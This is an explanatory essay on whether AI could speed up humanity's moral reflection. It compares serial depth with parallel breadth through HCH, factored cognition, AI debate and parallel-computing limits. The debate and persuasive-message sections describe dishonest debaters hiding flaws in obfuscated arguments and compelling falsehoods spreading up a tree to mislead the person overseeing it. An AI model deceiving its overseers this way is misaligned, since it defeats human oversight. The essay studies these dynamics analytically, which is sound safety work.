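# Serial Depth and Parallel Breadth in AI-Accelerated Moral Deliberation

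## Depth, breadth and speed in moral reflection

Moral deliberation is the process of deciding what is right and what is worth pursuing. People do it alone, in conversation and across generations, by comparing cases, proposing principles, hearing objections and changing their minds. Some philosophers expect AI systems to do part of this work far faster than people can. If AI supplied a million years of thinking in one calendar year, the same total could come from a million reasoners thinking for a year each or from a few thinking for much longer. Whether the results would be equally good is disputed, and no experiment has directly tested the whole question.

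### The long reflection

Much of the interest in the question comes from a proposal known as the long reflection. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord proposes that humanity first reach what he calls existential security, a condition in which the risk of extinction or permanent collapse is low and stays low. It should then take its time to settle what it values, and only afterwards take irreversible steps such as spreading to other planets. Ord told Andy Fitch, in an interview about the book for the Los Angeles Review of Books blog, that the reflection "could last for centuries". He pictured it as a public conversation that anyone could join.

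Others have proposed much longer periods. *Long reflection*, an entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, the EA Forum, lists proposals ranging from Ord's centuries, through the "tens of thousands of years" in a research agenda from Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, to the million years that the philosopher William MacAskill once suggested.

*Quotes about the long reflection*, a forum post by MichaelA (2020), collects the main passages from interviews in which MacAskill gave his reasons for a long reflection. He argued that Aristotle defended slavery despite being brilliant and morally serious, that people today probably hold views their descendants will find just as appalling, and that a civilisation that spread to the stars now would carry those errors with it. He therefore imagined perhaps 10 billion people spending 10,000 years debating what is of value. Given a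 future of billions of years, he compared this to a person thinking for a few minutes before choosing a career. His proposal leaves open whether the number of thinkers or the length of time matters more.

Felix Stocker and Robin Hanson doubt that the stages can come in this order. According to the EA Forum entry, they object that humanity could hardly remove nearly all existential risk without first making large and irreversible choices about global governance, space and the enhancement of human minds, which are the choices the reflection was supposed to inform. If they are right, some of the reflection has to happen before that risk is removed.

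MacAskill himself now expects time to be short. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI will probably compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, but they estimate that the number of AI systems the available hardware could run grows about 25-fold a year. Total research effort would therefore rise very steeply once AI contributes as much as people do. In their growth model, achieving a century of progress in ten years takes roughly a 600-fold rise in research effort over that period. They raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, and even their conservative projection gives a ten-million-fold rise. These projections extrapolate trends and concern technology, and nobody has a comparable model for progress in ethics.

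Moral decisions would still arrive at the new pace, including decisions that MacAskill and Moorhouse list about the rights of digital minds and the ownership of resources in space. People's brains would run no faster than before, which they compare to living through 1925 to 2025 while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. At ten times the historical speed, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real one, wrote that a decision made within twenty-four hours would have been quite different and far riskier. That is one participant's judgement about one crisis, but elapsed time seems to have changed the outcome. Ord and MacAskill wanted to spread moral reflection over centuries or millennia, and with only a few years available, AI is the obvious way to supply the thinking that people would not have time to do.

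### Four quantities

"A million years of thinking" runs together several quantities that can vary separately.

Total work is the thinking done by all reasoners combined. Parallel breadth is the number of reasoners, or lines of thought, running at the same time. Wall-clock time is how long the thinking takes in the outside world. Serial depth is the length of the longest chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before. A long proof in which every line uses the previous one has great serial depth, while a survey of a thousand unrelated cases has very little, however much work it takes.

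Take one year of thinking at a human pace as the unit, and call it a thinker-year. If *N* copies of an AI system each run at *s* times human speed for *T* calendar years, then

total work = *N* × *s* × *T*, and serial depth ≤ *s* × *T*.

The limit on depth does not depend on the number of copies. One copy can pass its result to another, but a step that needs an earlier result cannot start until that result exists. A million copies working in relay at human speed can therefore complete at most one year's worth of dependent steps in a year. Reasoners can also fall short of the limit, since one could spend a thousand years repeating the same arguments.

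| Arrangement | Breadth | Speed (human = 1) | Wall-clock time | Total work (thinker-years) | Greatest possible depth (thinker-years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many copies at human speed | 1,000,000 | 1 | 1 year | 1 million | 1 |
| Fewer, faster copies | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 year | 1 million | 1,000 |
| MacAskill's long reflection | 10 billion | 1 | 10,000 years | 100 trillion | 10,000 |

A million copies at human speed and a thousand copies at a thousand times human speed both provide a million thinker-years in one calendar year, but each copy gets one year of thinking in the first case and a thousand in the second. A hundred trillion copies at human speed could match the total work of MacAskill's long reflection within a year, but none of their chains of thought could be longer than a year. Matching its depth as well within a year would take 10 billion copies at 10,000 times human speed.

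The table makes human reflection look more continuous than it would be, because nobody thinks for 10,000 years. At thirty years to a generation, the long reflection would pass through more than 300 generations, and each would spend its early decades catching up with the last. Human thought does build up over centuries through books and teaching, but some of it is lost each time it is passed on. A single AI reasoner that could keep its train of thought for a thousand years would do something no philosopher has done. The arithmetic assumes that such a reasoner is possible, which is a separate question.

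### More copies, faster copies and forked copies

Forecasts of AI growth mostly concern the number of copies. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) multiply three yearly trends: computation per dollar grows 1.5-fold, spending on computation grows 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for the same job to a third. The product is about 11, which they round down to 10. Ten more years at that rate would increase effective computing power enough to run 10 billion AI instances for each one running today. Even if spending stopped growing, they estimate that the cost of a fixed AI task would fall at least fourfold a year, so after ten years a million copies would cost about what one costs now. They warn that each factor is uncertain, and that larger models, or uses such as AI research, may absorb much of the gain.

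These figures measure how much thinking a budget can buy, not how soon a given reasoner reaches its next step. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a developer with twice the computing power could double the time each AI researcher spends reasoning, instead of doubling the number of researchers. But at the same speed, twice the reasoning takes twice the calendar time, so when calendar time is fixed, only a faster reasoner can follow a longer chain of reasoning. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI systems to run much faster than brains, and they imagine one working on a single problem for the equivalent of thousands of consecutive human lifetimes.

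If breadth can substitute for depth, AI-assisted moral reflection needs little beyond cheaper copies, but otherwise speed is a scarce resource of its own. Growth economists assume that adding researchers in parallel often brings diminishing returns in technological research. They call this the "stepping on toes" effect, and MacAskill and Moorhouse include it in their model. The most ambitious proposal for relying on breadth in reasoning is HCH, an imagined tree in which a person answers a question by passing sub-questions to copies of themselves, who may do the same. However, some computations contain a part that extra workers cannot shorten at all.

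Unlike people, AI systems can be forked, which means copying a reasoner after it has thought for a while so that every copy starts with what it has learned. Suppose a system runs at a thousand times human speed and spends the first half of a calendar year on 500 years of study, reading all of moral philosophy and working through the main disputes. Its operators then make a thousand copies, and each copy spends the second half of the year on a different problem. Every copy ends the year with a thousand years of thought behind it, but the 500 years of study happened only once. A thousand separate reasoners would each have had to do that study, which would have taken another 499,500 thinker-years. Human societies constantly repeat study in this way, because every new moral philosopher starts from infancy.

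Forking saves work but doesn't change the limit on depth, and it creates two problems. The copies share any mistakes the original made before the split. They also diverge afterwards as each learns things the others don't, and because there is no simple way to merge a thousand diverging minds back into one, they have to report to one another, as people do.

### What a substitute would have to achieve

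Philosophers' standard account of moral inquiry is reflective equilibrium, which John Rawls named in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person begins with judgements about particular cases and with general principles, all of them open to revision, and looks for conflicts among them. Someone may hold, for instance, that the right act is always the one that saves the most lives, and also judge that a surgeon must not kill a healthy visitor to give his organs to five dying patients. One of the two has to change. The person might limit the principle so that it forbids using people as means, or might decide that the judgement about the surgeon was squeamishness. Either change will probably affect other beliefs, about war or vaccination, for example, and those need adjusting in turn. The process ends, if it ever does, when principles and judgements fit together and the person sees no reason to revise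 them further.

The claim that AI could substitute for a long reflection might mean at least four things, and whether it is true may depend on which is meant.

Matching the long reflection might mean reaching the same verdict. Asked whether anyone may own a digital mind, the AI process would give the answer that humanity would have reached after 10,000 years. A procedure that reached that answer without any insight would pass. But nobody has the long reflection's verdicts to compare with, and two long reflections might reach different verdicts, which would leave no single answer to match. MacAskill, in the passages that MichaelA collected, hopes that well-informed people with vast amounts of time would converge. If they did not, he says, he would become more suspicious of the idea that there is a fact of the matter.

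A second possibility is reaching a consistent set of views. Some of this work is easy to divide, since a thousand beliefs make 499,500 pairs and a separate checker could take each pair. But beliefs can clash as a group even when no two of them do. For example, any two of the beliefs that A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A are compatible, but all three cannot be true if "better than" is transitive. A thousand beliefs make about 166 million sets of three, and there are larger sets to check as well. Repairing a clash is also harder than finding one, since each repair may create new clashes. And consistency alone is a low standard, because a defender of slavery can be perfectly consistent.

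Someone might instead want moral understanding, which means grasping why something is right or wrong well enough to explain the reason and apply it to new cases. A person whose trusted adviser tells her that a contract is exploitative knows that it is, but she may be unable to explain why or to recognise another exploitative contract. Understanding has to belong to someone, so it is an awkward goal for a large group of reasoners who each hold one piece of an argument. An AI system might also gain this understanding without people gaining it.

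Finally, the aim might be to reach views that people would endorse, which is closest to what MacAskill wants. He is sympathetic to the idea that there are moral truths, but he called it "reckless" to tell obedient AI systems to work out what is right and then do it. He would rather have AI supply the arguments while people make the judgements, at least to begin with. In a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he applied the same view to everyday advice. He said a good AI adviser would help a person with an ethical dilemma reflect on her own values, and that it would be a mistake for it to announce that Kantianism is true.

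Requiring people to endorse the results of AI moral reasoning slows the process back down to human speed. If a million thinker-years of reasoning produced one page each, at 300 words a page, a person reading full-time at 250 words a minute would need about ten working years to read them all. In practice, people would read a summary, and it would be unclear whether they had endorsed the reasoning or only the summary.

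## Dividing a hard question among many short thinkers

People who could never read a million thinker-years of moral reasoning might settle for just the answer they would have reached themselves with enough time and help. That answer is hard to define exactly, because nobody has unlimited time. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018) offers a definition in *Humans Consulting HCH*, a post he first published in January 2016. He imagines a man called Hugh who has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he could consult the machine.

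### HCH and factored cognition

When Hugh uses the machine, he is in effect consulting a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano named this arrangement HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH".

Suppose the question is whether it is wrong to eat octopus. Hugh might ask the machine whether octopuses feel pain, how fishermen kill them, and whether an animal's pain matters less if the animal lives only a year or two. The copy who receives the question about pain might ask what octopus nervous systems are like and which behaviours go along with pain in other animals. Each copy combines the answers he gets into an answer to his own question and passes it back up.

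Christiano thought HCH was the best available way to specify precisely "a human's enlightened judgment". Every copy in HCH works for an ordinary length of time, so every judgement in the tree is one that the real Hugh would make. The alternative, asking what a person would conclude after thinking for 10,000 years, is hard to interpret because they might go mad or become someone else.

He also had doubts. If Hugh always passes his question on unchanged, the chain of copies never ends and nobody works on the question. More than one machine may also fit the definition. A commenter on the post imagined one that answers every question with the same message, which persuades any Hugh who reads it to repeat it as his own answer. Christiano agreed that HCH has no unique meaning when questions can be passed down forever, and that someone would have to rule out the bad versions. Passing down only questions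 smaller than the one received would solve that particular problem.

Nobody can build HCH exactly, but an AI system can approximate it by learning to predict what a person would say after consulting that same system. Christiano did not know whether such approximations would be as capable as the AI underneath them, or whether their answers would still reflect the person's judgement. If the person is cautious and refuses to act on strange advice, the system will be weaker but more likely to serve the person's interests.

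Whether even the ideal version could answer hard questions depends on the factored cognition hypothesis. This is the claim that people can break difficult thinking into small pieces, that someone who doesn't know the whole problem can do each piece, and that others can combine the results. The hypothesis has stronger and weaker versions, depending on who the thinkers are and how long each one has.

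In the basic form, often called weak HCH, a copy receives a question, answers it and disappears. Christiano later proposed strong HCH, in which a thinker can ask a copy follow-up questions and put copies in touch with one another. Ought, a research organisation that has run experiments on dividing up reasoning, explains the mechanisms in *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*. One of them is the pointer, a label that lets a thinker pass on a piece of information without reading it. Without pointers, a group of fifteen-minute workers could not sort a list of a million items, because nobody would have time to read it. Follow-up questions are harder to arrange with people than with AI systems, because engineers can save a model's state and return to it, which is impossible with a person's state of mind. Ought's workaround for people is to have a new worker read the old one's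 notes.

### The arithmetic of a tree

Suppose each thinker has one hour and asks ten sub-questions. Hugh consults ten copies of himself, those ten consult a hundred more in total, and the sixth level below him has a million. Counting Hugh, that makes 1,111,111 thinkers, whose hours add up to about 127 years of continuous thought. But an idea from the bottom level passes through only seven thinkers, including Hugh, so the longest chain of thought is seven hours.

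The figure of seven hours holds only if every thinker sends out all ten questions together. Often the answer to one question determines what to ask next. If each thinker asks in *r* rounds, waiting for one batch of answers before writing the next batch, then the longest chain below a thinker with *k* levels under him is

D(*k*) = 1 + *r* × D(*k* − 1), with D(0) = 1.

The total work stays the same in every row of this table, and so does the one-hour limit on each thinker.

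| How each thinker asks ten questions | Longest chain, in hours | In calendar time at human speed |
|---|---|---|
| All ten at once | 7 | 7 hours |
| Two rounds of five | 127 | 5 days |
| Five rounds of two | 19,531 | 2.2 years |
| One at a time | 1,111,111 | 127 years |

A tree can therefore have as much serial depth as its users like, but more depth takes more calendar time. In the last row, the tree is a single line of thought 127 years long, cut into one-hour pieces, with no parallel work. AI thinkers running at a thousand times human speed would finish it in about 46 days.

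These figures leave out the time each thinker spends waiting. Ought points out that if waiting counted toward the hour, the whole tree would have to finish within Hugh's hour, which would defeat the purpose. If the clock stops while he waits, he might keep thinking and get more than his hour. Ought prefers to stop the clock and give the rest of the job to a new worker, who knows only what the first one wrote down.

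Estimates of what such a tree could do are guesswork. One commenter asked Christiano to imagine ten levels, with each thinker asking ten questions and working for one day. That makes about 1.1 billion thinkers and three million years of thought, though the longest chain of dependent thought would last only ten days if everyone asked all their questions at once. Christiano put the result "in the ballpark of" going from no calculus to general relativity, provided the thinkers could use pointers, and added that most people were less optimistic. Physicists and mathematicians took roughly 250 years to make that progress. The commenter replied that one day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus.

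### Whether it works and how fast it works

The claim that a large enough group of short thinkers can solve any problem a single long thinker could is easy to confuse with the claim that the group can solve it sooner.

The simplest of Ought's designs is a line of workers rather than a tree. Each worker has fifteen minutes to read the previous worker's notes, make some progress and write notes for the next. A long enough line might imitate one person who thinks for years. But 1,000 hours of thought passed along a line still take 1,000 hours, however many workers are available, because each must wait for the previous worker's notes. The line is slower than a single person because each worker spends part of the fifteen minutes reading. At 250 words a minute, a worker could read only 3,750 words in that time and would have none left to think. Whatever the workers have learned must therefore fit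 into a few pages, or into pointers to other pages.

Ought observes that workers arranged in a line or a tree with pointers can in principle carry out any computation, because each worker need only perform one step of a universal Turing machine, a simple imaginary computer that can run any program. But someone would still have to write the program, and nobody has written one for ethics.

Alex Zhu, who has written a sympathetic guide to Christiano's research, also argues that enough time can make up for limited ability. He guesses that a person with an IQ of 180 who knew only arithmetic could prove Fermat's last theorem in 2,000 years, and that each drop of 20 points multiplies the time by a hundred. Someone with an IQ of 120 would need two billion years. The multipliers are invented, and several of those drops could make the proof impossible however long the person had. Even if he is right,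 his argument is about one very long chain of thought, and short thinkers working one after another at human speed would take two billion years to reproduce it.

### Skills that take years to learn

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that many short-lived thinkers could answer a hard question together, however fast they worked. In *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* he imagines agents who know arithmetic, can learn algebra within a day, and then cease to exist. He asks how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training neural networks that relies on second derivatives. A beginner can understand a second derivative by comparing it to acceleration, but Yudkowsky thinks no comparison would explain this method to someone without a working knowledge of calculus, which none of the agents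 would live long enough to acquire.

They might still manage it by following rules, as the workers who run a Turing machine do. Yudkowsky compares such an agent to an immortal dog trained to operate the machine, and calls the whole organisation a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after the philosopher John Searle's story of a man who produces Chinese sentences by rule without understanding them. Yudkowsky worries that the agents' good values would no longer help, because they cannot steer a plan towards good ends if none of them knows what it does.

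Christiano replies that this kind of thinking can probably be divided, and he proposes testing this by experiment on simple tasks where he and Yudkowsky disagree. He concedes that dividing the work does no better than letting one person think for as long as they like, but he expects people who think long enough to reach good enough answers.

The objection seems strongest against thinkers who start each day knowing little. Yudkowsky says he would trust a civilisation of long-lived Christianos to do good things. As he understands the plan, the one-day limit exists because training an AI to imitate people takes many examples, and month-long examples would cost too much. An AI system that had studied for 500 years before its operators copied it would not face the limit in the same way, because every copy would start out already knowing calculus or moral philosophy. The system would still have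 to go through that long sequence of learning once, before it was copied.

Zhu's *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* asks a related question, whether HCH could know at least as much as the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan. Ramanujan compiled nearly 3,900 results, and mathematicians have since confirmed almost all of them, but he often could not say where they came from. A friend once asked him about a street of houses numbered from 1 to *n*, where the numbers to the left of one house add up to the same total as the numbers to its right. If *n* is between 50 and 500, the answer is house 204 on a street of 288, which is easy to check because both sides add up to 20,706. Ramanujan immediately replied with a continued fraction that gave the answers for every such street.

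Zhu grants that explicit reasoning in small steps is enough to verify Ramanujan's results, but he sees no reason to think it could reproduce the intuitions that led to them. One commenter guessed that the tree would have to work out how Ramanujan's mind did it and then do the same. The commenter thought this was possible, but that the work required might grow far faster than the size of the problem. If some moral insight is like this, short thinkers might be able to check someone else's moral idea without being able to come up with it themselves. Checking may also be harder in ethics, which has no equivalent of adding up the house numbers.

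### Scarce interfaces

Some questions divide well into smaller ones. Supporters of HCH have used the example of choosing where to live. If a buyer considers 200 cities with 30 neighbourhoods each, and wants to find out 30 things about every neighbourhood, there are 180,000 small questions to answer. Copies of the buyer could answer these separately, other copies could judge each neighbourhood as a whole, and a knockout tournament could pick the winner.

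John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thinks most hard problems are harder to divide than the house search. The house search is easy because of its interface, meaning what each sub-thinker must be told and must report back. "Is there a park within walking distance?" needs no background, and the answer is one word. Wentworth argues that good interfaces are scarce because people find it very hard to discover new ways to split problems cleanly. He says anyone who could do it reliably would make a great deal of money, yet large organisations still work badly. He bases this view on years in and around companies that were trying to grow, where he saw that staff can build the wrong thing even when a manager explains the entire project without dividing it.

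He also describes a problem that adding staff can't fix. Someone who can't tell a real expert from a prestigious fraud usually can't identify someone who can. Asking a copy to choose the expert only passes the problem on, because the copy can't tell them apart either.

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has his own doubts about HCH, objected that Wentworth was generalising from organisations whose members want different things. Economic theories of why firms exist, and why they waste money, depend on people having conflicting interests. Without that conflict, most of the waste disappears from the models. Copies of one person share the same aims, so they have no reason to hide mistakes or claim credit, and HCH has as much free labour as it needs. Dai asked why these two advantages would not be enough.

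Wentworth answered that coordination goes wrong even among people who get along and want the same thing, and that he had seen this in start-ups of about twenty people. Another participant gave the example of a shared house early in the covid pandemic. The residents spent hours every week negotiating what each of them could do, until they replaced the rules with a charge of one dollar per "microcovid", a one-in-a-million chance of infection. Most of the negotiating then stopped. The residents had trusted one another all along, but had lacked an easy way to communicate how much each activity mattered to them and how much risk it imposed on the others.

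This is evidence that finding things out takes a lot of work, and Dai could accept it, because a tree with unlimited labour can do that work. Unlimited labour doesn't help when the person at the top has framed the question badly. MacAskill's example of Aristotle shows how that could happen in ethics. A million copies of Aristotle, asked how a master ought to treat his slaves, might produce careful and humane advice on food, rest and punishment, all of it addressed to masters. Any copy could challenge the question, but they would all share Aristotle's reasons for not doing so.

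### Persuasive messages

Wentworth has another worry, which applies even if every thinker means well. A copy far down the tree ignores his question and instead reports that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the argument is gripping enough, the copy above passes it on, and so does the next. Because each thinker must choose what to report, the messages that reach the top are those that people feel they have to pass on, whether or not they are true.

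A bigger tree makes this worse. In the tree described above, if one in a thousand of the million thinkers at the bottom happened on a compelling but false argument, a thousand such arguments would start up the tree and compete for attention. The one that reached Hugh might be among the most persuasive falsehoods anybody in the tree could devise, even though no single thinker had tried to deceive him.

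Other participants in the debate suggested that frequent experiments would help, since a failed test refutes even a gripping theory about chemistry. Ethics has few such tests. A copy can compare a moral argument with his intuitions about cases, but a sufficiently gripping argument may change those intuitions. The problem is therefore probably more serious in ethics than in science, though nobody has measured it in either.

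### Checking the work and finding the flaw

Defenders of HCH answer most of these objections by saying that the tree needn't be efficient. Hugh could use 99% of the small tree for checking and still get about 11,000 hours of original thought. Instead of dividing his question himself, he could pass it whole to something like a scientific community, in which some teams try different approaches and others criticise them. Checking does lengthen the chain, though, because a critic has to wait for something to criticise. If every thinker asked five copies for answers and then five more for criticism, the longest chain would grow from seven hours to 127.

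Wentworth replies that Hugh must know what to check for. If the tree never asks the right question, Hugh can't discover this by watching it work unless he already knows the question. Wentworth makes an exception for a simulation of people reflecting for a very long time. It might miss things too, but it would do as well as those people would have done anyway. For any other arrangement, someone would have to show that it would miss no more than the simulation, and Wentworth doesn't see how they could.

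Ought recognises a version of this problem. Each worker may do nothing that looks like a mistake to him, and the whole may still go wrong because nobody sees all of it. Ought suggests giving workers a command that turns the entire tree into an object they can inspect. It then notes that this is circular, since a group that could reason well about something so large might not have needed the help. Simple errors also add up. If each thinker in the small tree makes a serious mistake one time in a thousand, the tree will contain about 1,100 serious mistakes, and Hugh cannot know which ones matter.

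A mistake would be easier to find with an opponent trying to expose it. In AI debate, a method that Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a human judge, who doesn't have to read the whole tree. At each level the critic points to the sub-claim it identifies as false, and the two systems argue about that one next, so six steps can lead the judge to one bad claim among a million.

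The critic has to know which claim is false. Beth Barnes and Christiano reported in 2020, after trials with human debaters, that a dishonest debater can build an argument so large that nobody, including its author, can locate the flaw. They called these obfuscated arguments. Suppose a number hundreds of digits long is the product of two big primes. A computer can show almost instantly that the number is not prime, without finding either factor. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime, divides the possible factors into ten ranges, and claims that each range contains no factor. Nine of those claims are true. The honest debater knows that one is false but not which, so he has a one-in-ten chance of guessing correctly. If the ranges are split ten ways at each of six levels, his chance of reaching the flaw is one in a million. A judge could run the primality test in this case, but most questions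 have no such shortcut.

Arguments in moral philosophy sometimes lead by small, plausible steps to a conclusion that seems plainly wrong, and readers can't say which step to reject. In mathematics the honest debater is right to keep rejecting the conclusion, but in ethics people who did so have sometimes been wrong, as many defenders of slavery were when they met arguments they could not answer.

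In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras published a form of debate that deals with part of the problem. One debater, the prover, breaks the claim into parts. The other, the estimator, gives each part a probability of being true and doesn't have to name the false one. The prover must then choose an estimate to dispute and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate moves to that part. In the example, the estimator can give each range a 90% chance of being free of factors. A prover who has no idea where the factor lies cannot show that any of these estimates is wrong, so he gains nothing by hiding the flaw from everyone. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras prove that, under certain conditions, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as a dishonest one uses.

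One condition is stability, which means that small errors in the estimates for the parts must not greatly change the answer to the main question. A case built from many separate considerations, none decisive, can meet this condition, but a long deduction from a single moral principle often can't, because one weak step may overturn the conclusion. The proof also requires a judge who answers the smallest questions reliably. People agree about whether one number divides another, but if the question about octopuses comes down to how much an octopus's pain counts against a diner's pleasure, two careful judges may disagree.

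## Computations that extra workers cannot shorten

Debate can spare a judge from reading the whole tree, but someone still has to do the reasoning in it. How long that takes depends on which steps must wait for others to finish. Computer scientists have studied the same problem with processors since the 1960s. Some of their results apply to any group of workers, including philosophers, while others depend on unproven conjectures.

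### Brent's bound

A piece of reasoning can be drawn as a chart with a box for each step and an arrow from each step to any later step that needs its result. The total work *W* is the number of boxes, and the serial depth *D* is the number of boxes on the longest path along the arrows. If *p* workers each complete one step per round, they need at least *W*/*p* rounds to finish. They also need at least *D* rounds, no matter how many workers there are.

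Richard Brent showed that workers never have to do much worse than these two limits. His result, which computer scientists call Brent's bound, goes back to *The Parallel Evaluation of General Arithmetic Expressions* (1974):

time with *p* workers ≤ *W*/*p* + *D*.

We can prove this by sorting the steps into *D* layers, so that each step depends only on steps in earlier layers, and having the workers finish one layer before starting the next. A layer of *w* steps takes *p* workers at most *w*/*p* rounds, plus one more for any remainder. Adding up the *D* layers gives the bound.

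The HCH tree with six levels below Hugh contained 1,111,111 hours of work and had a depth of seven hours when everyone asked all their questions at once. By Brent's bound, a thousand workers could finish it in 1,118 hours, or about 47 days. A million could finish in about eight hours, and a billion would still need seven. Extra workers stop helping much beyond about 159,000, which is the total work divided by the depth.

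The bound ignores communication time. *Limits to Parallel Computation* (Greenlaw, Hoover and Ruzzo, 1995), a textbook on problems that are hard to speed up with parallel computing, describes the usual idealised machine, in which any number of processors can read and write a huge shared memory in almost no time. People and AI systems have to read one another's reports, so their charts need extra boxes for reading, many of which will lie on the longest path.

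### Amdahl's law

Gene Amdahl, who designed computers at IBM, had already made a related argument. Amdahl (1967), in *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities*, held that effort spent on parallel processing is wasted unless sequential processing speeds up by nearly as much. The formula that now carries his name assumes that a fraction *f* of the work is strictly serial and that the rest divides perfectly among *N* workers:

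speed-up = 1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*)/*N*).

However large *N* becomes, the speed-up can never exceed 1/*f*.

Suppose a moral reflection would take one thinker a hundred years, and 5% of it is strictly serial. A million copies of that thinker, working at the same speed, would finish the other 95 years of work in about 50 minutes, but the whole reflection would still take five years. Running the serial part a hundred times faster would cut the total to about 18 days.

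| Strictly serial share of a 100-year reflection | 100 copies | 1 million copies | 1 million copies, serial part 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.5 years | 50 years | 6 months |
| 5% | 6 years | 5 years | 18 days |
| 1% | 2 years | 1 year | 4 days |
| 0.1% | 1.1 years | 37 days | 10 hours |

Nobody has measured the serial share of moral reflection, so we don't know which row applies. The table also applies only to a fixed amount of work. In 1988 the computer scientist John Gustafson objected that people with more processors usually take on larger problems. Given ten years instead of five, the million copies could spend five years on the serial part and the other five doing five million years of separate work, such as examining individual cases. The reflection would then be much broader, but its central line of argument would be the same length.

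### Steps that only look serial

Amdahl's law takes the serial share as given, but a step may be serial only because of the chosen method. Greenlaw and colleagues illustrate this with sorting. An obvious way to sort a million items is to divide them among many processors, have each sort a batch, and then merge the batches in pairs. The last merge is a bottleneck because one processor has to go through all million items.

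A different method avoids the long serial step by assigning a processor to every pair of items to record which is larger. An item's place in the final list depends only on how many others it is larger than. Processors can count these by adding up the results in pairs, then adding the sums in pairs, and so on, which takes about 20 rounds. The method uses a trillion processors.

Brent's paper shows something similar for arithmetic. It proves that *p* processors can evaluate any expression containing *n* numbers in 4 log₂ *n* + 10(*n* − 1)/*p* steps. This holds even when every operation seems to need the result of the one before, as in a calculation that starts with some number, multiplies it by 4, adds 7, multiplies by 2, adds 1, and continues like this through a million numbers. A million processors can finish that calculation in about 90 steps.

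While one team does the first half of the calculation, a second team can work out how the final answer depends on the first team's result. If that result is *x*, the four operations above turn it into 8*x* + 15. Brent proved that the final answer always takes the form (*Ax* + *B*)/(*Cx* + *D*), so the second team only has to find four numbers.

People reason this way about ethics when they give conditional answers. One group can study whether octopuses feel pain while another works out what diners should do in either case. This works as long as the second group can say in advance how its conclusion depends on the first group's finding.

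### What theorists conjecture about serial problems

A clever method can remove a step that looked serial, so theorists ask how fast the best possible method would be. The class P contains the problems that one processor can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some power of the input's size *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. Within P, the class NC (short for "Nick's Class", after the computer scientist Nick Pippenger) contains the problems, such as sorting, that parallel processors can solve in time limited to some power of log *n*, using a number of processors limited to some power of *n*. For a million inputs, log₂ *n* is about 20 and its square is about 400, so problems in NC can be solved very quickly with enough processors.

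Nobody knows whether every problem in P is also in NC. Most researchers suspect that some are not, and the most likely exceptions are the P-complete problems. One example is the circuit value problem. Given a network of simple logic gates, each of which takes its inputs from earlier gates, the problem is to determine whether the last gate outputs true or false. Working through the gates in order is easy, but nobody has found a fast parallel method that works for every such network. A fast parallel method can translate any problem in P into a circuit of this kind, so a fast parallel solution to the circuit value problem would give one for every problem in P.

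In their 1995 book, Greenlaw and colleagues believe that P-complete problems are inherently sequential, but they acknowledge that they know of no problem anyone has proved to be so. The question is still open. They rely partly on repeated failures to get large speedups, such as those of the compilers of the time. These programs, which translate software into machine instructions, could rearrange ordinary code to run in parallel, but they usually made it only five to ten times faster.

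### Following links and repeated squaring

Two computations that both look like long chains show what determines whether extra workers can shorten a computation. In one, a table lists 1,001 items with the name of the next item beside each, and the last item has its own name beside it. A reader who starts at the top and follows the links needs 1,000 look-ups, and each must wait for the one before it.

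If everyone can see the table, a worker at each row can help follow the chain faster. In the first round, each worker looks up the item named in their row and copies down the item listed there, so every row now points two links ahead. Each later round doubles that distance, so after ten rounds every row points 1,024 links ahead, past the end of the chain. Computer scientists call this pointer doubling. It takes about 10,000 look-ups instead of 1,000, but finishes in a hundredth of the time. A team of lawyers could use it to trace a ruling back through a long line of precedents, provided each ruling named the precedent it relied on.

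The other chain comes from cryptography. *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto* (Rivest, Shamir and Wagner, 1996) presents a puzzle intended to keep an encrypted message unreadable until a chosen amount of time has passed. The solver squares a given starting number, divides by a very large number *n*, and keeps the remainder, then repeats the procedure on each new remainder as many times as the puzzle specifies. The final remainder unlocks the message.

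With *n* = 77 and a starting number of 2, the remainders are 4, 16, 25, 9 and then 4 again. When *n* has hundreds of digits, the remainders go on too long for anyone to find a repeat. Pointer doubling would work in principle, but its table would need a row for every possible remainder, which is too many to build.

The puzzle's creator has a shortcut because she made *n* by multiplying two secret primes. For *n* = 77, she knows the primes are 7 and 11, so she can multiply 6 by 10 to get 60 and quickly find that 2¹⁰⁰⁰ leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 60. She then needs only 2¹⁶, which is 65,536 and leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 77, the same result as a thousand squarings. Someone who doesn't know the primes has to do all thousand, as far as anybody knows.

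Rivest and colleagues claimed only that repeated squaring "seems" to be intrinsically sequential. They expected many computers to be no faster at it than one, but a fast computer to be faster than a slow one. A puzzle that Rivest set in 1999 has been a small test of this. It required about 80 trillion squarings and was meant to last 35 years. According to Rivest, in *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions*, a computer could then do about 3,000 squarings a second, at which rate the puzzle would have taken some 845 years. He expected chips to become much faster, but squaring sped up more than he had allowed for.

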